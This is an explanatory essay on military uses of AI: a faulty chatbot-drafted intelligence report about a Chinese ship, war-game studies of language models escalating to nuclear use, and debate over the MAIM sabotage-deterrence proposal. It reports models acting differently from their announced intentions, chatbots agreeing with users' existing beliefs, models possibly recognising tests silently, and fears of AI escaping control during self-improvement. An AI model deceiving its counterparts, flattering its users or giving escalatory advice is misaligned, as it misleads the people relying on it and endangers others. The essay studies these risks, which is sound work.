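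CNN could not establish whether the tool was commercial or official. The difference may matter little for accuracy, since a former senior official described the government's own tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's request for comment.

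One source said the report "almost started a war", but an earlier mistake suggests some caution about that claim. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

China had agreed to that inspection, however. An armed boarding without consent, in the middle of a war, could have led to shooting if the crew resisted, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993. A war would still have required both governments to keep escalating after the mistake was discovered, so it is safer to conclude only that the United States came close to a serious and avoidable clash with a nuclear power.

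### More reports than anyone can check

The Yinhe case shows that analysts make such mistakes without AI. But a chatbot makes it easier to produce a finished report before anyone has tested its conclusion. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Ynetnews notes that military leaders are used to trusting the standard format, so using AI for the formatting made a guess look like the result of ordinary analysis.

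Checking has not sped up as much as analysis. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* says an analyst may receive connections between pieces of data in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

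Suppose, using invented figures, that an office writes 20 reports a day and 2 per cent contain a serious error. Its reviewers can check 20 reports a day and catch 90 per cent of the errors in them. If AI lets the office write 60 reports a day but the office hires no more reviewers, 40 go out unchecked.

| | Reports a day | Serious errors written a day | Serious errors sent out a day |
|---|---|---|---|
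| **Without AI** | 20 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| **With AI, same error rate** | 60 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| **With AI, half the error rate** | 60 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Without AI, the office sends out a serious error about once every 25 days. With AI, it sends one out on most days, although it writes only three times as many reports. Even if AI halves the error rate, the office still sends out more than ten times as many serious errors as before. To keep them at the original level without more reviewers, AI would have to cut the rate of serious errors by a factor of 21. A better policy would be to let reviewers choose which reports to check, starting with any that could lead to the use of force.

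Reviewers who use AI themselves may also become less careful. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the answers, and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools too much.

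A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. If two people each miss one error in ten, independently, they both miss only one in a hundred. But if both ask the same chatbot and believe it, together they may miss nearly as many as one person would. Somebody checking the ship report needed to return to the manifest and the intercepted signals.

People caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off, when much of the safety margin was gone. One source told CNN that AI had produced similar false claims elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has given the number of errors or compared it with the number analysts make without AI.

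### Did competition with China cause the lapse?

Fear of falling behind China is one reason the United States is hurrying, and officials say so openly. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Only months before the incident, the strategy had also told the armed forces to give millions of staff access to chatbots.

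That makes a link plausible, but no source proves one. The analyst might have used a chatbot without encouragement from Hegseth. Nobody has shown that an official waived a check on this report, or that the analyst was hurrying because of China.

The war with Iran is at least as good an explanation. Washington had vowed not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, so a report of nuclear components fitted what the military was already looking for. Defense One also cites a Princeton paper that found chatbots tend to agree with their users and make them more confident in what they already believed. If the analyst asked a leading question, the answer may have reflected the analyst's suspicion.

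The chatbot's log and the analyst's instructions would help determine whether pressure for speed contributed to the error. It would be partly to blame if the analyst skipped a required check to save time, but if no rule required a check, the more basic problem would be the lack of rules. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that no single standard governs how they verify AI output.

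Even without a proven cause, the incident would have harmed others. The United States would have gained any benefit of acting quickly on good intelligence, but the ship's crew would have faced an armed boarding party because the intelligence was bad. China would then have had to decide whether the boarding was a mistake or a deliberate act of force. The new US-China channel for AI incidents might have helped if it had existed by then.

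### Would safety rules hand the race to China?

President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, Trump and some of his allies still opposed drastic curbs, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. The reasoning is that safety rules slow a country down, China will not slow down in return, and losing to China would be worse than the accidents the rules might prevent.

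The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has argued more moderately that the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). This is true, but it does not settle how much checking to do. Even a rule that analysts must confirm a chatbot's claim before forces act on it would leave plenty of risk.

China is interested in military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that China's armed forces sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The requests show what the military wanted to buy, but not whether it got working systems or how carefully it tests them. American restraint would probably not end China's pursuit of military AI, but that matters only for rules that would give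 China an advantage.

Checking the ship report would have given China no advantage. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours, so American aircraft could have kept watching it while someone reread the manifest. Because acting sooner on a false report gains nothing, the United States would be better off with such a check whatever China did, and this part of the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. A mobile missile launcher could disappear in much less time, so a rule for that case would have to allow faster decisions.

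A rule's effect on the American lead also depends on whether it delays the use of a model or slows the development of the next one. If American models are six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, a military that waits 90 days before using each new release would still have models three to five months ahead of China's newest. That delay would not grow from one release to the next, but if a rule made American companies develop models more slowly, China could close a little more of the gap every month.

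Having the newest model may matter less than knowing how to use it. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, argues that the Pentagon could overtake China by learning faster, connecting systems faster and replacing what does not work. This is the strongest argument for Hegseth's approach, but it depends on finding out what does not work. A department that tracks how many people use a tool but not how often the tool misleads them will learn slowly, even if it deploys new versions quickly.

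*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay by the law professor Gilad Abiri, disputes the broader belief that countries can gain security by giving up AI regulation. Abiri argues that technical leads are too brief to justify a lasting loss of safety, noting that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. In his view, deregulation makes everyone less safe by spreading tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

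Abiri's argument about brief leads is only partly convincing. Small differences in test scores can hide large differences in ability, and American models have stayed months ahead since he wrote. Supporters of speed can also use the argument themselves, because a country with a short lead loses it sooner if it pauses. Abiri is right if being ahead brings only ordinary, temporary benefits, but nobody knows whether a lead of a few months could give one side a permanent advantage.

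Whether rules help innovation depends on the rule. A clear testing standard can save a company from negotiating with every customer, while a slow approval process can keep a useful tool from soldiers for years. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public chatbots, and its companies have stayed within months of American ones. That record does not settle the matter, because the Chinese rules are largely about political content and do not cover military use.

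Abiri's argument about security fits the ship incident best, since an unchecked chatbot nearly caused a clash that would have harmed both the United States and China. The incident has little bearing on the larger dangers he describes, such as biological weapons or AI beyond human control. It supports checking intelligence reports more than it supports regulating the whole industry.

Trump's reasoning is strongest for rules that would leave one side exposed in battle. If American air defences had to wait for human approval and enemy missiles could arrive before anyone gave it, the United States would reasonably refuse the rule unless China accepted the same limit and there was some way to check. But the United States can label reports written with AI, or require a person to read the original evidence before forces board another nuclear power's ship, without China's agreement.

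## War games played by people and by language models

War games let researchers run similar crises many times, with people or language models playing the leaders. The games can help show whether AI makes crises more dangerous in general, which a single near miss at sea cannot do. Some of the results are alarming, but they depend heavily on the rules of each game.

### Two early experiments

In 2020, RAND ran a war game in which people commanded forces equipped with autonomous weapons in an imagined future conflict in Asia. The speed of the machines caused unintended escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve. A single game like this can show how a crisis might go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

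In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues used language models instead of people as the players. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries, which could do anything from making a diplomatic visit to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers scored how far each model escalated and found that all five did so in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published a brief on the study, notes that the most escalatory and erratic model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback. In that training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those people rated highly.

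Those models are now several generations old. Newer ones reason more elaborately about their opponents, but they have not become reliably peaceful.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

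On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

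When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once it escalated to nuclear demonstrations and beyond, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it, though the same pattern would appear if Claude's actions were just more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 matched its own 75 per cent of the time and otherwise tended to do less than it had threatened, so its opponents learned to discount its threats.

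The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation, as a share of its games.

| | Nuclear signalling | Level of tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a milder act, also in 95 per cent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

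The figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that made the threat without firing anything appears to count as having reached the level of use. Payne also lists only 28 actions at that level, out of about 650 choices, leaving out those made on the last turn of a game.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never did. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, but a rule that simulated accidents raised them to the maximum. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. At a 10 per cent chance each time, a model that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

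None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The scoring probably explains part of this. The game awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so any concession lost territory to an opponent who did not make one, and the models could see the results of earlier turns. Payne takes Claude's success in games without a deadline as support for Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who argued that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. But the scoring partly built that advantage into the game.

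### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. In one contest over mineral rights, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would win outright, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited strike and won.

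If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

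The mineral contest is better evidence for the effect of a deadline, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there even though the instructions did not mention them. A known last turn could also tempt human players to betray each other, since nobody can punish them afterwards.

Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling it out. This explanation would fit the result for the untrained model in the 2024 study, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. If Payne is right, a safety test without a deadline could make a model look much more cautious than it would be in a crisis.

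### Other tests of nuclear advice

Later studies address some of the same questions as Payne's tournament, but they used different designs and are not replications. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 situations written by experts, about half of them crises that could escalate. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

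Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers about crises recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using the weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These percentages look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. His games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 45 per cent of games would include at least one. The scoring and the pressure of a continuing contest may explain much of the remaining difference.

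The advice was also inconsistent. Only the order of the options changed between the five versions of each crisis prompt, yet all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries can make strategic sense. But a planner who asked a model to play a rival might get an exaggerated version of that rival's reputation, and then prepare for it.

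*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario that removed nearly every strategic reason for restraint. The models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent varied the language and how well the country was doing, and ran each version 30 times.

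The table shows how often four of the models launched when the prompt was in English.

| | Losing | Level | Already sure to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 had usually held back in Payne's open-ended games, but here it destroyed a defenceless enemy even when it gained nothing. Calling it peaceful or warlike therefore means little without a description of the test.

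The language of the prompt also mattered for some models, even though the strategic situation was identical each time. Sonnet's launch rate when it was sure to win fell from 40 per cent in English to zero in Japanese. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. Telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced 37 per cent. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims.

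### Racing and brinkmanship

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios with the structure of well-known games. These included the prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister had to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly while a rival faced the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

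The measure was how often a model chose the action that was best for both sides together.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| **Average of all 15 models** | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Across all the scenarios, the models failed to choose the best action for both sides 39 per cent of the time. A model that recommends racing in a prisoner's dilemma may be giving the selfish advice that a government wants. GPT-5.2's 31 per cent failure rate in the trust dilemma is therefore more troubling than its 59 per cent rate in the prisoner's dilemma, because in the trust dilemma it often gave up an outcome that both sides preferred to every other.

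Most models were better at avoiding a collision in Chicken, though the scoring there was also more lenient, often giving full marks when only one side backed down. The results suggest that many models would join a race more readily than they would refuse to swerve. Cobben and colleagues also found that changing the games improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and that adding a mediator worked best.

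GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered all the scenarios, but two people checked a sample of 30 and agreed with each other on the type of game in 26. The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had recognised the scenarios as tests, and found almost none. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

### When people run the race

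Unlike the games described so far, Intelligence Rising begins before the rivals have their weapons. It is a role-playing game about the race to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and its players act as governments and technology companies, mostly American and Chinese. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

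The players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Theft of models and technical secrets was among the most common events in the games. Companies told governments that they cared about safety, but often gave it low priority in their own work.

The world may not be safe even if the leading country is careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard can cut its own precautions but cannot attack. A real laggard could attack, and it may fear losing its independence even if the winner's AI works as the winner intended. Better safety work does not remove that fear, and a more reliable AI might even be a better tool for dominating others.

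Suppose a longer lead lets the leader cut the risk of an AI disaster from 40 to 10 per cent, but also gives its rival a reason to attack. If a war would be as bad as the disaster, the longer lead makes the world safer only if the chance of an attack stays below one in three. The leader would need to reassure its rival as well as test its AI.

The organisers similarly came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states. But agreements were hard to reach unless governments stepped in, and players often cheated on them.

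The three lead facilitators drew these lessons from memory, and their expectations may have affected what they noticed. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its sessions averaged less than five hours, so players had little reason to protect a relationship that would end the same day. Intelligence Rising is good evidence that people playing the lagging side can find an attack attractive, but it cannot show how likely a real government would be to order one.

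### What games can say about real governments

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. They also plausibly explain why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep most of their doubts private. A model trained on published writing may therefore imitate leaders who are more warlike than real ones.

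This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave, but a weaker one to using them as a warning about AI advisers, because there the models' own habits are what matter. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, says that major powers already use AI in war games, but that its role in actual military decisions remains uncertain.

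Models may also answer differently when they take the question to be a game. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates may therefore be weak evidence of what those models would advise in an obviously real crisis. But a military planner might also describe a strike abstractly, as one option on a list, and avoid the same refusals.

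Neither people nor models have to live with the consequences of what they do in a war game. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne suggests that leaders' fear is one reason, though he adds that the world may simply have been lucky. A 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts and gave different answers depending on the scenario.

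The best-supported finding across all these designs is that decisions depend on how the scenario is presented. Besides the effects of deadlines and language, sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models in the benchmark more likely to recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models also differed widely in every recent study, so a country's choice of supplier could affect its rivals. The evidence that falling behind encourages the use of force is weaker. Both human players and some models showed this pattern, but the scenarios usually gave the losing side a reason to fight.

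These games provide no way to estimate how often AI would lead a real government to start a war. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may behave differently.

A government that uses a model to decide faster benefits from the speed, but its rivals share the danger of bad advice. It could reduce that danger without anyone else's agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with and without a deadline, and referring the question to people who have time to think if the answers differ. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, five attempts at the same question produced conflicting answers on 57 per cent of the crisis prompts.

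## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players often attacked when a rival was about to win the AI race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect real governments to be tempted to do the same. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to disable its project, by cyberattack first and by force if necessary.

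Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can hope to catch up. But if it expects a rival's AI to bring lasting dominance, it has to act before the rival finishes building it or not at all. This makes the fear of dominance the strongest pressure towards escalation, even though nobody knows whether such dominance is possible.

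### How MAIM would work

The argument starts with a scenario in which only one country has superintelligence. That country's AI scientists could design new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that American assurances would not reassure Russia.

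*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A country that was a few months ahead when this began could end up far ahead, since those months might contain years of ordinary progress. Developers would also be more likely to lose control during a recursion, because people would be supervising very little of the work. Other countries therefore have reason to fear such a project whether or not its developers keep control.

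Rival states also have the means to interfere. Leading AI projects need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Attackers would start with small, covert steps such as corrupting a training run. If those failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. A leader that foresaw this would decide not to bid for dominance.

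The threat of sabotage makes a government count a cost that it would otherwise ignore. Even if it cares nothing for its rivals' safety, it has to consider what they might do to its data centres. If the threat works, it reduces the externality of the leader's progress.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the original paper for blurring whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that it is both. The prediction is that governments will have the motive and the means to disrupt a rival's bid for AI dominance. The recommendation is that they make this situation more stable by telling each other what they would attack, agreeing on a ladder of responses, allowing inspections, and not protecting their AI projects so heavily that the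 protection looks like escalation.

The prediction could be right and the recommendation wrong, because governments may sabotage each other's projects even when doing so makes everyone less safe.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on the line

Unlike a nuclear launch, an AI project may be neither easy to see nor obviously hostile. Its developers could hide it or spread it across many sites, and a rival that can see the buildings may not know how capable the model inside is. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Foreign spies would usually know less than the developers do. A finished model can also improve when people give it better tools.

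Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies exist to spy on rivals, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds the claim about inspections circular. A state that cannot tell when a rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to respond, so it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to bring them about. It could threaten something broader than the AI project, but that would be far more dangerous. His argument is weaker against the claim about spying, since lax security lets a rival learn a good deal without permission.

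Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI on its own. But companies hand over such work gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. If machines did 30 per cent of the research one year, 50 the next and 70 the year after, no single step would stand out as the moment to attack.

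Abecassis worries that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. A government that needs two months to detect a recursion and two more to prepare an attack can interrupt one that takes a year but not one that takes three weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets flying near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it is more careful than it would be if there were no risk.

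Both examples show that vague threats can deter, but they involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile. Training a new model is ordinary business for an AI company, so a government may not realise that it is close to provoking sabotage, in which case the threat cannot deter it.

### Stopping the project

Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges and probably hit only 11 per cent of those it could have affected. AI developers monitor training closely and can return to a copy of the model saved before an attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

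A delay might still prevent dominance, because the dominance rivals fear comes from a large gap. American models are about six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would remove most of their lead. But China would have to keep sabotaging them, and American sabotage of Chinese projects could open the gap again.

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the state may have little to lose by trying.

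Suppose, with invented figures, that lasting dominance is worth 20, an attempt costs 1, and rivals stop the attempt with probability *q*. The attempt is then worth 20(1 − *q*) − 1, which is positive unless sabotage works at least 95 per cent of the time. If rivals also punish a failed attempt with damage worth 10, its value falls to 20(1 − *q*) − 1 − 10*q*, and sabotage has to work only about 63 per cent of the time to deter it. Because punishment makes deterrence much easier, Abecassis expects MAIM to drift towards it, but punishment means attacking things besides the AI project, which is more likely to start a war.

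Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that races anyway. Such a rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose methods that alarm others less. They add that if it ignores repeated warnings and fortifies its project, its hostile intentions will be clear. This last inference is unreliable, because a frightened state would fortify its project too, especially after others had threatened to attack it.

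*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on states leaving some of their most valuable computers exposed. Better security, normally a purely defensive step, can frighten rivals here, much as a missile shield does in nuclear strategy. Leaving a model exposed also makes it easier for criminals to steal.

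### Surviving the reply

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of nuclear threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it protects American power stations from China, it may also protect American data centres, in which case MAIM fails.

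Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and whether it was deliberate. An AI project that breaks down is no use to its owner, whatever the cause. But the owner will still look for someone to blame. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. If Russia did so covertly, the United States might mistakenly retaliate against China.

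Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates for the main steps gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as described.

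His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, since the United States might instead move its data centres underground. The numbers are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much of the danger comes from a threat that one side carries out and the other defies. In those cases MAIM would add the risk of war to the risks of the race, and countries outside the rivalry would bear part of both.

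### Would one nuclear power attack another's AI programme?

A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. States have gone to war for this reason, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. They add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme.

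Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States accepted such a risk over Soviet missiles in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

A hypothetical example shows why that evidence would matter so much. Suppose leaders consider domination by a rival half as bad as nuclear war, and think an attack has an even chance of preventing it. If they think the rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination, an attack is worthwhile only if its risk of causing nuclear war is below 2.5 per cent. If new intelligence raises their estimate of the chance of domination to 80 per cent, they would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 20 per cent.

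Preventive attack may therefore be unlikely today but become much more likely within months. Governments now hold back because their leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, but leaders who think this will also do little to keep it under control.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there becomes a war. Delaney adds that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

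### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is bent on reaching superintelligence first. By contrast, an American commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a project to build AGI on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme. Rendall and colleagues suspect that American technology companies exaggerate the Chinese threat because they benefit from policies meant to counter it. Another reason to doubt the threat, according to Delaney, is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

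There is evidence on the other side. China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Abecassis sees a clear intention to match or surpass the United States in every field through science and technology. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues more harshly that China knows it is behind in leading models and hardware, and so gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. NIPP compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during nuclear arms control.

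Much of this evidence fits either view. A government that wanted AI for its factories and armed forces would buy many of the same chips as one that wanted superintelligence. Silence could mean secrecy or lack of interest, and a shortage of computing power could hold back a country that was eager to race. The public record shows that China is competing hard in AI, but not that it has made superintelligence a national goal. American policy is not consistent with an all-out race either, because the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

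How much harm an American sprint would do depends on whether China is already racing. If it is not, a sprint could give it a reason to start, creating much of the danger the United States was trying to escape. If China is already racing in secret, American restraint would remove less of the danger and might let China take the lead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is relevant in both cases, because China could fear an American superintelligence without trying to build its own.

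### Kreps's case for getting there sooner

Most of these arguments treat faster progress as a danger to other countries. The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are more likely to miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. A faster and more open race could shorten that period and give governments similar expectations. AGI might then help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings. If she is right, a country that brings AGI closer makes others safer, so the externality is positive.

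Suppose the uncertain period carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is then about 18 per cent over twenty years, but only about 5 per cent over five. If haste raises the yearly risk to 4 per cent, however, five years are about as dangerous as twenty were at 1 per cent. In this example, shortening the period from twenty years to five is therefore safer only if it raises the yearly risk less than about fourfold. This calculation leaves out any danger from AGI itself.

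Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. The fear that drives MAIM would also be strongest in the last months before a rival's breakthrough, so a short race could still end in an attack.

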